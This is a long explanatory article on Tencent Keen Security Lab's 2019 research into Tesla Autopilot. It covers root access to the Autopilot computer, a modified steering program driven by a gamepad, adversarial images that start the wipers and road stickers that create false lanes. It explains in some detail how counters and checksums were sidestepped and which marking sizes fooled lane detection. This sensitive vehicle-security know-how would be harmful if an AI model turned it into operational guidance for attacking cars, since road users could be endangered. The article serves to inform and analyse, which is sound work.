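# Steering a Tesla with a game controller: Keen Security Lab's 2019 takeover of the Autopilot computer

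## The car, its Autopilot computer and how the researchers gained access

In March 2019 Keen Security Lab, a security research team at the Chinese internet company Tencent, reported that it had steered a Tesla Model S with a wireless gamepad. The researchers first took control of the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and could then turn the wheels even when Autopilot was off.

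Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) gives the technical account of the takeover and also covers attacks on the car's cameras. The test car was a Model S 75 with version 2.5 of Tesla's Autopilot hardware and software release 2018.6.1. Customers had the same release, and owners in the Tesla Motors Club forum thread *2018.7 a3159ea* described driving with it and complained that the central screen sometimes rebooted on the road.

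### From the Autopilot computer to the wheels

Autopilot on this car was a Level 2 system, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (no human driver needed anywhere). At Level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must supervise at all times. Autopilot could keep the car in its lane, maintain a distance from the car in front, park, change lanes once the driver confirmed, and drive the car out of a garage on request. It relied mainly on cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors.

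Many small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), run a modern car. Each has a narrow job, such as controlling the doors or the parking brake. They exchange short messages over shared wiring called a CAN bus. A Model S has several of these buses, including one each for the chassis, the powertrain and the body.

Autopilot's steering commands start in the Autopilot computer, which the lab's papers call APE. Its circuit board held two nearly identical Nvidia processors. The researchers concluded that only one did the real driving work, because the cameras connected only to that one. The computer ran a heavily customised version of Linux. Tesla had not encrypted the software image, so the researchers could take the programs apart and work out what each one did.

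The same board holds the gateway chip, or LB (for "lizard brain"), a much smaller processor with its own software. It monitors traffic on the CAN buses and controls the fan and whether the large processors are on. It also sits between the Autopilot computer and the rest of the car. A steering command goes first to the gateway chip, which repackages it and sends it over the chassis bus to the power steering unit (EPAS). This unit has a control unit and an electric motor that normally help the driver turn the wheel, but can also turn it to an angle the Autopilot computer specifies.

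The Model S has a second gateway, called the central gateway, which is easy to confuse with this chip. It sits between the touchscreen side of the car and the CAN buses. The French security company Synacktiv (2023) showed the same basic division in slides on its own Tesla research, with entertainment and wireless connections on one side, control units and moving parts on the other, and a security gateway in the middle. Keen's earlier attacks went through the central gateway, while the 2019 steering commands went through the gateway chip on the Autopilot board.

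### What root access gives an attacker

Root access is full administrative control of a computer, which lets someone read and change any program running on it. One program on the Autopilot computer generates steering commands, so an attacker with root access can change those commands where they are generated, regardless of what the cameras record.

The gateway chip and the power steering unit run their own software, and root access to the Autopilot computer does not by itself let anyone rewrite it. Tencent Keen Security Lab acknowledged that even with full access, its researchers still had to get past a redundant bus, counters in the messages and the isolation between the car's networks before a false steering command would work.

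The lab had met the same problem in its 2016 attack. *Free-Fall*, the paper by Nie, Liu and Du on that attack, describes how the researchers gained root access on the central display computer and then needed separate ways into the instrument cluster, a communications module and the central gateway. Some of these were very easy to get into, but the gateway took more work. Even once the researchers could put messages of their choice on the CAN buses, some units rejected them in certain circumstances. The trunk, for instance, would not open at high speed until the researchers had also tampered with the gateway.

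Later Teslas kept this layered arrangement. NIST's *CVE-2023-32156 Detail*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, describes a way around the Model 3 gateway's check on new software. An attacker could use it only after gaining the ability to run privileged code on the entertainment system. "Root access" to a Tesla is therefore an incomplete description without the name of the computer.

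### Keen Lab's route, 2016 to 2018

Tencent Keen Security Lab announced its first Tesla result, *Car Hacking Research*, in September 2016. The team could remotely control an unmodified Model S, both parked and moving. The researchers got in through the car's web browser, took over the central display computer and the central gateway, and reached the CAN bus. They could move the seats and mirrors and open the trunk. More seriously, they could disable the stability control unit at low speed, which left the driver without power assistance for steering or braking. This made the car harder to steer, but it did not let the attacker choose where the car went.

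The attack was hard to build. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, noted in *Tesla Gateway ECU Vulnerability* that the browser had to be running and that an attacker needed a chain of separate exploits and custom software for the car.

In a statement quoted in InsideEVs' *Hackers Gain Remote Control Access To Model S, Tesla Pushes Security Fix*, Tesla said it had sent out an update within ten days of receiving the report. CISA dates that update to September 18, 2016, the day before Keen's public announcement.

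As part of this response, Tesla introduced code signing, which checks that new software is genuine. Tesla attaches a cryptographic signature to its software, and the car rejects any software whose signature does not match. The car had previously relied on checksums, which are numbers computed from a file's contents. A checksum can detect accidental damage but offers little protection against an attacker, who can alter the file and compute a new checksum.

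Most control units are too small to verify signatures themselves, so Tesla had other parts of the system do it. According to Nie and colleagues, the central gateway verified the program that performs updates, and that program then verified each control unit's software before installing it. This was a sensible way to protect old, weak hardware, but it relied heavily on the gateway's first check.

In 2017 the lab got around that check. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) announced a second attack that went all the way from outside the car to the CAN bus. To show that they controlled many units at once, the researchers made a Model X perform a synchronised light show. Tesla sent out patches that July, and the lab told owners to check that they had version 8.1 (17.26.0) or later.

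The lab did not present the details until the Black Hat security conference in August 2018, when it added the Autopilot computer as a new target. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Over-the-Air* that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs would be the first presentation to demonstrate a break-in to an Autopilot module. They went from the browser to the central display computer and from there to the Autopilot computer. According to the slides of the talk, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *How we Remotely Compromised the Gateway, BCM, and Autopilot ECUs*, the flaw that allowed the last step had existed for less than a month before Tesla fixed it in mid-2017.

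The lab may have been the first to present a hack of the Autopilot computer publicly without being the first to carry one out. In *Tesla*, the pseudonymous researcher green (2020) later described breaking into the computer at around the same time.

### How remote was the access?

In 2019, Tencent Keen Security Lab listed among its contributions proof that it could "remotely gain the root privilege of APE and control the steering system". The lab demonstrated the root access and the steering control on different software.

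The lab had documented the full route from outside the car for release 17.17.4, from 2017, but the steering experiments used release 2018.6.1. For that later release, the paper's appendix includes a script that gains root access to the Autopilot computer and notes that Tesla fixed the flaw in release 2018.24. The script covers only the last part of the route, because it starts from inside the car's internal network, where the central display computer sits.

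The 2017 attack can't simply supply the earlier steps, because Tesla had patched it and Tencent Keen Security Lab noted that cars had a newer browser engine in 2018. So the 2019 paper does not document a complete route from outside into the car that the researchers steered.

The lab may still have had a working remote route into the car. It had built one two years running, and in 2019 it wrote as though remote entry were settled. However, its wording about the flaws it used suggests reuse. The paper's conclusion describes the work on 2018.6.1 as based on "previously shared vulnerabilities", and the Chinese announcement, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), says that the team gained control of Autopilot on that release through known vulnerabilities. The researchers probably used flaws they already had so that they could get on with the steering,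 which was the part that interested them. Neither text specifies who knew of these flaws, or since when.

"Remote" can also mean sending commands from a distance to a computer the attacker already controls, rather than breaking into it from a distance. The lab's evidence for this is much better. Once the researchers controlled the Autopilot computer, the gamepad's movements reached it through a mobile device over Wi-Fi or a 3G phone connection. The paper describes that link in some detail for version 2018.6.1.

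Press coverage tended to merge the break-in from outside the car with the steering takeover. The Register's *FYI* (2019) described one continuous hack, from a malicious web page to a stranger steering the car, although it noted that the attacker in the demonstration was sitting in the front seat. The lab published the break-in and the steering takeover for different software releases.

### Tesla's reply and the dates

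Tencent Keen Security Lab's English announcement, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), includes Tesla's response. Tesla said that it had fixed the "primary vulnerability" with a "robust security update in 2017" and then "another comprehensive security update in 2018", both released before the lab reported this research. It also said that it had never seen a customer affected. The Register reported that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter, "Solid work by Keen, as usual".

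The 2018 part of Tesla's reply fits the lab's account well. The lab credits the fix to release 2018.24, which began reaching customers around late June 2018, judging by a report from the electric-car news site Electrek. That was about nine months before the lab published. Tesla did not name the release, but 2018.24 is probably the update it meant, or part of it.

The claim of a 2017 fix is harder to explain. If the "primary vulnerability" is the flaw that gave the researchers root access on 2018.6.1, a release from 2018, then no update in 2017 can have fixed it. An inactive line in the lab's script refers to release 17.17.4 on the older Autopilot hardware, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the same method worked in 2017 and still worked after that year's patches.

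A more charitable reading is that Tesla meant the route shown at Black Hat, which it did close in 2017. On this reading the statement is accurate, but it leaves out that another way into the same computer remained open on customers' cars until the summer of 2018, which an owner would want to know.

green gives some support to this second reading. By that account, Tesla changed how it protected administrative logins on the Autopilot computer in August 2017 and added a stronger check against altered software in December, and neither change kept intruders out. This is one pseudonymous source who is openly scornful of Tesla, so the verdict deserves some caution. Still, Keen's root access on 2018.6.1 is independent evidence that the 2017 measures were not enough.

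Tesla said its updates came before the lab's report, while the lab said in its announcement that Tesla fixed the Black Hat attack immediately after the lab reported it. Both statements can be true, since the lab may well have reported the 2017 attack and the steering work separately. Neither side gave the date Tesla learned of the flaw in 2018.6.1. Tesla might have found it alone, or the lab might have told Tesla about it before reporting the steering research. The phrase "previously shared" would fit the second possibility.

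According to MIT Technology Review, a Tesla spokesperson told Forbes that the company had fixed the steering vulnerability in its most recent software update. This conflicts with the dates of 2017 and June 2018, because the most recent update in spring 2019 should have been a later one. The report is a second-hand paraphrase, so Tesla's written reply is more reliable.

Tesla said it had never seen a customer who had been affected, and nothing in the lab's work contradicts that. The researchers demonstrated the attack on a test car and reported no victims. But Tesla did not explain how it would have noticed an affected customer.

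## How a gamepad movement became a steering command

The researchers turned the wheels by altering the program that produces the genuine steering commands. Even with root access, they couldn't do it by sending false commands alongside the genuine ones.

### The normal path of a steering command

When Autopilot steers, a program on the Autopilot computer runs the camera images through neural networks that detect lanes, cars and other objects. The results go to a controller, which places the car on a map that the software builds during the drive and works out what the car should do next. Tencent Keen Security Lab looked only briefly at the controller, because most of its code is unrelated to images.

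The controller's instructions then have to leave the Autopilot computer. Its programs exchange data through shared memory, which is memory that several of them can read and write. A separate transmitting program reads the instructions there and converts them into messages, such as the steering command, that the car's other control units can use. The same program also sends Autopilot's commands to the windscreen wipers.

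Tesla isolated the Autopilot computer from the chassis bus, so the transmitting program has to send the steering command through the gateway chip. The program wraps the command in a network packet, labels the packet with its destination bus, and sends it to the chip over Ethernet. The chip unwraps the command and sends it to the power steering unit as an ordinary CAN message. The command also goes to the electric parking brake, though the lab doesn't explain what the brake does with it.

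The researchers reconstructed this from Tesla's programs, and they cautioned that their reading of the vision software might not match Tesla's original design.

### What the command carries

The steering command has four parts:

- The **requested angle** is how far the steering should turn.
- The **control type** marks what kind of control the Autopilot computer is asking for. During assisted driving or automatic parking, the transmitting program sets it to "steering angle control", and the gateway chip then lets the Autopilot computer steer through the power steering unit.
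- The **running counter** goes up by one with each new message, so a receiver can notice a missing or repeated one.
- The **checksum** covers the rest of the message, so a receiver can notice if part of it has changed along the way.

The control type works as a kind of permission, but the Autopilot computer sets it, so anyone who controls that computer can set it too.

The bus hardware adds an error check to CAN messages, but that check covers only the trip along the bus. The transmitting program computes the steering command's checksum before the message leaves the Autopilot computer, so the checksum also covers the Ethernet part of the trip.

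In a toy message of four numbers, including a counter and a checksum, the checksum might be the sum of the other three (Tesla's real rule is different). The receiver adds up those three numbers, compares the result with the checksum, and checks that the counter has gone up by one.

| What happens | Angle | Control type | Counter | Checksum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program sends a genuine command | 5 | 1 | 7 | 13 | Accepted |
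| Interference changes the angle on the way | 9 | 1 | 7 | 13 | Rejected, because the sum is now 17 |
| A stuck program sends the first command again | 5 | 1 | 7 | 13 | Rejected, because the counter should be 8 |
| An attacker writes a new command | 30 | 1 | 8 | 39 | Accepted |

The attacker's command passes because it follows the same rules as a genuine one, and those rules involve no secret. An attacker can compute a valid checksum for the message, as with Tesla's older software files, and anyone who can read the earlier messages knows which counter value comes next.

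*can-train-and-test* (2023), a paper on detecting attacks in CAN traffic, notes that CAN's own error check has the same weakness. CAN also sends every message to every unit on the bus, so one compromised unit can read all the traffic. *Automated Fuzzing of Automotive Control Units* (2021) notes that any unit on the bus can also send messages under another unit's identity. To prove who sent a command, a car needs message authentication, which relies on a secret key.

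### Why commands from outside the program failed

An attacker could easily forge a command in the toy example. On the real car, Tencent Keen Security Lab had root access and had worked out the checksum, but reported that it still could not steer by sending its own commands from the Autopilot computer to the gateway chip. It attributed this to the counter, a timestamp and a redundant bus.

The counter causes trouble for the attacker because the genuine program keeps running. Suppose it has just sent command 7 and the attacker inserts a false command 8. The genuine program then sends its own command 8, so the receiver gets two commands with the same number, which is the kind of fault the counter is meant to detect. If the attacker skips to 9 instead, the sequence has a gap.

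EV Fault Code's *EPAS_d077_KFC_STEERING_CONTROL*, an entry in a third-party list of Tesla fault codes, says that a steering command with an invalid counter or checksum disables the power steering unit's external angle control, the function that lets another computer set the steering angle. The entry doesn't specify a model year, so it may not describe the test car exactly. If it does, an attacker who sent invalid commands would have disabled the function that the attack depended on.

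A timestamp records when a program created a message, so a receiver can reject old ones. A genuine command that an attacker recorded and replayed later would fail this check. The lab did not describe how the car checked the timestamp.

The redundant bus is the least clear of the three. The lab called it the "PARTY CAN-bus" and described it as a private bus connecting the Autopilot computer and the gateway chip. The name seems to be Tesla's own, since *Abbreviations and Symbols*, from the Model 3 service manual, lists a "Private (Party) CAN Bus". The lab suggested that the bus was there for redundancy "or maybe other security considerations".

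The private bus may carry a second steering request, which the car compares with the one on the chassis bus. If the chassis bus carries a request for 30 degrees and the private bus carries one for 5, something is wrong. Alternatively, the private bus may carry only a regular signal confirming that the Autopilot system is working properly.

Newer Teslas have something like the second arrangement. Tessie, a service that tracks Tesla fault messages, lists an alert called *EPAS3S_a127_apsCntError* for the Model 3 and for the Model S from 2021 on. On these cars, the power steering stops accepting angles from another computer if the counter in a separate monitoring message doesn't go up correctly. The monitoring message seems to come from the "Autopilot Processor Secondary", which receives messages from the power steering over the Party bus, according to Tessie's *APS_w146_epas3pMiaPartyBus* alert.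 An attacker on such a car would have to keep two sets of messages in order. The Model S that Keen steered was older and may have worked differently.

### Why changing the angle inside the program worked

The researchers then used the transmitting program instead of competing with it. With root access, they modified the running program at the point where it finishes each steering command. They replaced the angle with their own and left the program's counter and timestamp in place. They also made sure that the command was set for angle control and went to the chassis bus.

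In the toy example, the program prepares command 8 with an angle of 5. The researchers' code changes the 5 to 30, and the message goes out with a checksum of 39. The altered command replaces the original, so the sequence has no duplicate or gap. The gateway chip gets a well-formed command from the program that normally sends it, at the usual time.

This accounts for the counter, the timestamp and the checksum, but the researchers didn't explain how they satisfied the redundant bus. The transmitting program may have supplied both buses, so a change inside it would have reached both. Or the private bus may have carried only a sign that the Autopilot computer was working, and the computer was still working during the attack. Either explanation fits, but if the same program feeds both buses, the second adds little protection against a software takeover.

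### One movement of the stick

With the transmitting program under their control, the researchers could have typed in angles by hand. They built a gamepad link to make the result easier to see. One movement of the stick went through these steps:

1. The gamepad sent the movement to a mobile device over Bluetooth.
2. The mobile device converted it into a steering command with a specific angle.
3. The altered transmitting program, which checked the mobile device for new commands at regular intervals, fetched this one over Wi-Fi or a 3G phone connection.
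4. The program sent the command on to the gateway chip, which passed it to the power steering unit, and the wheels turned.
5. The Autopilot computer sent the measured steering angle back to the mobile device, which used it to work out the next command.

The mobile device needs the current steering angle because the steering command specifies an angle, while a person with a gamepad thinks in terms of "a bit more to the right". Suppose the steering is at 10 degrees and the operator nudges the stick to add 5. The device must add 5 to the current 10 to request 15. If it treated the steering as straight, it would request 5, and the car would turn less sharply when the operator wanted it to turn more sharply. This example is only an illustration, since the lab didn't publish the calculation it used.

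Every step takes time, and the lab did not report the total delay. If the wheels turned 0.2 seconds after the stick moved, for example, a car at 8 km/h would travel about 0.4 metres before the steering responded, and a car at 100 km/h would travel about 5.6 metres. If the faster car were pointing 2 degrees away from the direction of the lane, it would drift about 20 centimetres sideways over that distance, and the operator's correction would be for a position the car had already left.

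The actual delay may have differed from 0.2 seconds, and it probably varied. A command that reached the mobile device just after the car had checked for one had to wait for the next check. A 3G connection would also usually be slower and less steady than Wi-Fi, and the lab listed both without specifying which it used in each test.

The Register pointed out that the attack depended on constant communication with the car. The lab didn't describe what happened if the connection dropped. The steering might have stayed at the last angle, or the program might have gone back to sending Autopilot's own angles. Staying at the last angle would be much worse at motorway speed, and the operator couldn't intervene.

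### Results in different driving modes

Tencent Keen Security Lab reported four results, each in a sentence or so.

| State of the car | Reported control of the steering |
|---|---|
| Parked | No limitations |
| Just shifted from reverse to drive | Control at around 8 km/h |
| Assisted driving at high speed | No limitations |
| Assisted driving off | Control "by one chance" |

The second result probably comes from automatic parking. Drivers often shift from reverse to drive while parking, and the researchers explained that the Autopilot computer seemed to treat the car as if it were parking itself. The steering command exists partly for automatic parking. The 8 km/h figure is probably an upper limit, since cars park slowly, but the lab's wording could also mean that the researchers tested at that speed.

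The third result is the most alarming. The lab called the mode involved "adaptive cruise control", a term that usually means a system that manages only speed and the distance to the car in front. Physics World's *How to hack a self-driving car* places adaptive cruise control one level below Autopilot, at Level 1, where a car can control its speed or its steering but not both at once. But the lab also said the steering command was designed for "adaptive cruise control" mode, which makes sense only if that mode includes steering. The researchers were most likely using the term loosely to mean Autopilot driving along a road.

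One piece of evidence against this reading is that elsewhere in the paper the lab uses Tesla's name for the steering feature, Autosteer, so its researchers knew the difference between Autosteer and cruise control. But if they meant cruise control alone, they could steer the car at high speed in a mode that normally leaves steering to the driver. That would be a stronger result, and it seems odd that they didn't point it out.

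"High speed" is given without a figure, and "without limitations" is also vague. The second phrase could mean that the researchers could turn the steering wheel as far as they liked, or only that their commands kept working at every speed they tried. A sharp turn at 100 km/h could easily cause a crash, so they are unlikely to have tested the full range of angles at such a speed.

### Steering with Autopilot off

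The fourth result is the hardest to interpret. The lab wrote that even when the car is not in "adaptive cruise control" mode, the steering wheel "can be also compromised by one chance". The phrase is probably an awkward translation, and its possible meanings imply different levels of danger. It might mean that the attack worked once and the researchers couldn't repeat it, that it worked only some of the time, or that an attacker gets one opportunity before the car stops accepting commands.

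Tencent Keen Security Lab was more confident in its announcement, writing that it could control the steering with a gamepad "even when the Autopilot system is not activated by the driver". The Chinese version is slightly clearer: an attacker can use Autopilot's functions to control the direction of travel even if the owner has not switched Autopilot on. Neither version includes a phrase like "by one chance".

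The paper's first two results are enough to make the announcement true, even without the fourth, because the driver hasn't switched on Autopilot in a parked car or in one that has just gone from reverse to drive. But a reader of the announcement would naturally picture a driver steering by hand on the open road who suddenly loses control to someone else. The only published support for that case is the "by one chance" sentence. The lab clearly showed steering without Autopilot switched on at low speed, but left it uncertain at higher speeds.

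### What the video shows and what the lab left out

The lab released a video with its paper. GearBrain's *Hackers trick Tesla Autopilot to swerve into opposite lane using white stickers* describes the car changing direction as the front-seat passenger uses the controller.

The video is good evidence that the gamepad could steer a moving car, but much weaker evidence that someone far away could do so. The passenger could see the road through the windscreen and feel the car turn, while a distant attacker would need a live view of the road. The link the lab described carried steering commands one way and the measured steering angle the other, with no video. An attacker could perhaps add a video feed or follow in another car, but the lab didn't report doing either.

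The lab also didn't report how many times the researchers tried the attack in each mode or how often it succeeded. Its four short statements are enough to establish that the attack was possible, which was probably all the lab wanted from this part of its research. But readers can't estimate from them how often the attack would work on another Model S with the same software.

The lab reported steering the car with the gamepad but described no experiment in which the gamepad accelerated or braked it. In the paper's conclusion, the researchers wrote that they used the gamepad to "wirelessly drive the car", and the Chinese announcement has a similar heading, although the text below it refers only to the direction of travel. The Autopilot computer also controls speed during assisted driving, so an attacker might have been able to change that too.

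Some press coverage claimed more than the lab did. Boing Boing (2019) reported that the gamepad overrode the car's steering wheel, and that an attacker could take over the car "completely" when it was parked or on cruise control at high speed. The lab reported unlimited control of the steering in those two modes, not of the whole car. The lab didn't describe a test in which a driver tried to steer the other way.

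## How taking over the software differs from deceiving the cameras

In the gamepad attack, the researchers took over the software and changed the steering command itself, so what the cameras recorded no longer mattered. The lab's other experiments were perception attacks, which leave the software intact and change the scene in front of the cameras, so that Autopilot's normal processing produces a wrong command.

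Suppose the road is straight and the correct steering angle is 0 degrees. In a takeover, the attacker replaces the 0 with 30 or any other number. In a perception attack, the attacker sticks a line that bends left onto the road, and Autopilot calculates an angle of 5 degrees to follow it. The attacker hasn't forged the steering message, so no check on the message itself can reveal the attack.

### Making the wipers run on a dry windscreen

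Tencent Keen Security Lab started with the automatic wipers because their software is much simpler than the steering software. Traditional automatic wipers use an optical sensor to detect moisture on the glass, but Tesla used a wide-angle camera and a neural network. The network scores each image between 0 and 1 for how likely the windscreen is to be wet, and another part of the software uses the score to set the wiper speed.

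The researchers wanted an adversarial example, an input altered to make a neural network give a wrong output. In a well-known case the lab cites, faint noise added to a photo of a panda made a network label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, though the photo looked the same to a person.

Many ways of finding such noise require knowing, or estimating, how each pixel affects the score. The researchers couldn't read the network's inner workings, and each try on the car took at least a second, so they needed a method that used few tries. They chose particle swarm optimisation:

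1. They generated 50 random noise patterns and added each one to the same camera image.
2. They ran the 50 altered images through the car's own network and recorded the scores.
3. They shifted each pattern towards its own best version so far and towards the best version that any of the 50 had reached.
4. They repeated this until the score stopped rising.

The score rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204, although the researchers could hardly see any difference between the two images. When they uploaded the altered image to the Autopilot computer, the wipers started running very fast.

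In this test the researchers fed the image straight into the software. An attacker outside the car can't do that, or alter every pixel that a camera records. So the researchers put a television in front of the car, let the car's camera film it, and used the resulting scores to choose the next picture. Scattered black and white dots barely raised the score, perhaps because the camera couldn't resolve them. Worley noise, a computer-generated texture that can resemble stone or water, worked much better. The lab reported that it had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen.

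### Hiding a lane line and inventing one

The researchers then tried to make Autopilot miss a real lane line. In camera images, heavy noise over the left line made it vanish from the software's output, but lighter noise had almost no effect. Patches around a line on a real road also made it disappear from the car's central display. These patches were the smallest change the researchers made, but they still thought a driver would notice them. They judged lane recognition to be robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

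A network that accepts worn and broken lines might also accept marks that aren't lines. The researchers added three tiny squares to a camera image, and the software detected a lane with high confidence. They then put small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the painted lines stop. With Autosteer on, Autopilot treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right and followed them to the left. By the middle of the intersection, it was treating the left line of the road on the far side as its own right line, and the car drove into the oncoming lane.

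*Too Good to Be Safe*, a follow-up paper by Jing, Tang and colleagues from Keen and academia, studied the same car model and software release in more detail. The researchers divided the strength of the false lane each possible marking produced by the marking's visibility, so a faint mark that produced a strong lane scored highly. Long, narrow marks scored best. On a real road surface, the software detected a lane from one white sticker 1 cm wide and 1.5 metres long.

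In the researchers' crossroads test, the car averaged over 40 km/h, moved 5.1 metres sideways and continued in the oncoming lane. They gave no success rate for this test, so it shows that the attack can work but not how reliably.

### Comparing the two kinds of attack

| | Software takeover | Perception attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Root access to the target car's Autopilot computer | A place to put stickers or a screen where the cameras will record them |
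| Must Autopilot be on? | Not at low speed; unclear at higher speed | Yes for the lane attack; the wiper attack needs only automatic wipers |
| Choice of path | Any steering angle the car accepts, changeable during the drive | Only a path that markings can suggest, fixed once they are in place |
| Who is exposed | Each car the attacker has broken into | Any car with the same weakness that passes the spot |
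| What a driver could notice | The wheel turning for no visible reason | The markings, then the car following them |
| Repair | A software update that closes the way in | Better lane recognition and cross-checks against other information |

A takeover is harder to achieve but gives the attacker far more control. Someone who puts stickers on a road can't redirect a car once it has started to turn, or easily choose which Tesla the stickers affect.

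Deceiving the cameras is harder to prevent than taking over the software. Tesla could fix the flaw that gave root access without changing how Autopilot recognises lanes. To counter the sticker attack, Jing and colleagues suggested rejecting lines that are too small or bend too sharply, adding doctored images to the training data, and checking the lane against oncoming cars, radar and GPS.

These repairs have drawbacks. A stricter filter might also reject worn but genuine lines, which could make it easier to hide a lane. Ordinary GPS can be off by several metres, about the width of a lane, so it couldn't reliably detect this error on its own. Checking for oncoming traffic seems more promising, but it doesn't help on an empty road.

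### Why root access doesn't make the camera attacks a takeover

While developing the camera attacks, the researchers used root access to their own car to feed in test images and read the network's scores. These tests were closer to a takeover by the definition above, because the researchers changed data inside the computer. The attacks with the television and the stickers changed only what was in front of the cameras.

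Tencent Keen Security Lab said that the wiper and lane attacks do not require root access to the target car. Jing and colleagues made the same assumption in their attack, in which the attacker studies one car, then puts markings on the road to target other cars of the same model. Root access helps the attacker design the attack, but the victim's car does not have to be compromised.

This is a reasonable assumption, because cars with the same software release run the same network. But the researchers describe only one test car and report no trial on a second car that they hadn't opened up. Small differences in how a camera sits or how clean it is could weaken the effect.

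Fixing the root flaw therefore helps here only by making newer software harder to study. It doesn't remove a weakness that attackers have already found.

### How press reports merged the findings

CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* first attributes the car's move into the wrong lane to a firmware vulnerability that gave outsiders remote control of the steering. The next paragraph describes the stickers, which involved no remote control. The article then reports that Tesla had fixed the "primary" flaw, so a reader could easily conclude that an update had also fixed the sticker problem.

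The article also describes the researchers placing stickers over road markings, but according to the lab, they put the stickers on the ground at an intersection. The car had no painted line to follow there, so the test didn't show that stickers could pull a car away from a clearly marked lane.

MIT Technology Review treated the findings separately, describing the stickers as an adversarial attack and adding that the researchers had hijacked the steering wheel "using another method".

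### Tesla's replies to the camera findings

Tesla answered the camera findings differently from the gamepad attack, arguing that they weren't realistic rather than announcing a fix. In its reply on the wipers, which Tencent Keen Security Lab published, Tesla said the researchers had put a television directly in front of the windscreen. It added that the automatic setting was still in beta and that drivers could control the wipers by hand.

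This reply is mostly convincing. The lab suggested that an attacker could use a roadside screen or the advertising displays on the back of some Chinese taxis, but it didn't report testing either. Wipers running on a dry day are also more of a nuisance than a danger. The experiment is more useful as evidence that researchers could fool a commercial neural network without examining its inner workings.

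Tesla replied that the lane attack was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to. Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, sided with Tesla in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*. He compared the altered road to a booby trap and argued that it would be extremely hard to set a limit on what a carmaker should guard against. His argument has some merit, since tampering with a road can also make human drivers crash.

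But the reply depends on drivers paying attention, and some don't. CyberScoop mentioned a Tesla driver whom California police had arrested the year before for allegedly falling asleep while driving drunk. It also cited a fatal Tesla crash that US investigators blamed partly on insufficient system controls.

Jing and colleagues argued that even an alert driver might react too late. They calculated that a car at about 40 km/h can move 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds, while drivers take 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to respond to something unexpected.

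The 0.918-second figure looks too low for a car that starts out pointing straight ahead. The sideways distance is about ½ × acceleration × time², so moving 5.1 metres in that time would take about 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can usually deliver. The figure does fit a car already heading 30 degrees off course when the timing starts.

At a more plausible 3 m/s², the same movement would take about 1.8 seconds. If the driver responded after 1.3 seconds, the car would already be about 2.5 metres off course, which could put most of it in the next lane. So the argument is still reasonable, although the driver would have a better chance than the paper implies. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites supporting evidence from a study by Sato and colleagues, in which patches on the road made lane-centring systems leave their lane within a driver's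 reaction time.

Tesla's emphasis on artificial settings also leaves out the errors that camera systems make when nobody is attacking them. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a car with flashing emergency lights. Detection software identified the car with more than 90% confidence when the lights were off, but its confidence sometimes fell below 40% when they were on. The researchers used publicly available detectors because they had no access to Tesla's, so the result may not apply to Autopilot. Still, drivers routinely encounter flashing lights, and an attacker could buy them online.

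Tesla's position has changed little. It told Jing and colleagues that their attack could change the car's behaviour, stressed that drivers must stay attentive, and didn't mention any plan to fix it. It told Feldman and colleagues that adversarial changes to the environment fall outside its bug bounty programme, which pays researchers who report security flaws. According to FreightWaves, Tesla didn't pay a bounty for the 2019 report either.

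### Perception attacks on newer cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tests published attacks, such as ones that hide a road sign, against commercial sign-recognition systems in production cars. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions of these systems but didn't carry over to others, and overall success rates were much lower than expected.

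A likely reason for the low success rates is what the paper calls spatial memorisation. Once a car has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory even if it fails to detect it in later images. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to fool the car continuously from the moment the sign comes into view, while creating a false sign may require only a brief success.

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that people would take for graffiti or advertising but that sign-recognition software would read as a stop sign or speed limit. The pictures fooled the systems of two leading car brands in 97% of tests.

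That figure is for recognising a sign, and a false sign doesn't always change how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites research in which attacks caused more than 70% of detections to fail but had no effect on the driving system as a whole. Ma and colleagues did report unnecessary emergency stops, but in a separate evaluation of the whole driving system, not on the two brands' cars.

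The two sign studies tested different kinds of attack, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. But the difference between hiding a sign and creating a false one resembles what Keen found with lane lines in 2019. Hiding a real line took conspicuous patches, while a few small stickers were enough to create a false one.

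## What the takeover showed about the checks between computer and steering

By altering one program, Keen's researchers made the car accept steering angles of their choice. This supports a conclusion about the car's design, which takes three steps:

1. The car turned its wheels in response to well-formed commands from the Autopilot computer.
2. An altered program on that computer could produce well-formed commands with an angle the attacker chose.
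3. The safety of the steering therefore depended on nobody altering that program.

Tencent Keen Security Lab observed the first two. The third is an inference that assumes no other part of the car would have blocked a dangerous command. The lab wrote that its method could put "any value of steering angle" into the command, but this doesn't show that the wheels would have turned to any angle. On the road, the power steering unit may have had a limit on the angle that the researchers never reached.

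The uneven results across driving modes also suggest that steering depended on more than a valid command. Otherwise, it should have worked as well with Autopilot off as with it on. The gateway chip or the power steering unit may have taken the driving mode into account, or the transmitting program may have behaved differently when Autopilot was off. The safest conclusion is that, in the modes where the attack worked, no check stopped the commands the researchers tried.

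### The second processor

The second Nvidia processor on the Autopilot board could have provided an independent check. If both processors had calculated a steering angle and the gateway chip had compared the results, an attacker would have needed to compromise both processors.

The lab saw no sign of such an arrangement. Data from the radar and other sensors reached both processors, but the cameras and a separate graphics chip connected only to the main one. The researchers called the second processor "only something like a 'stub function'", meaning a placeholder.

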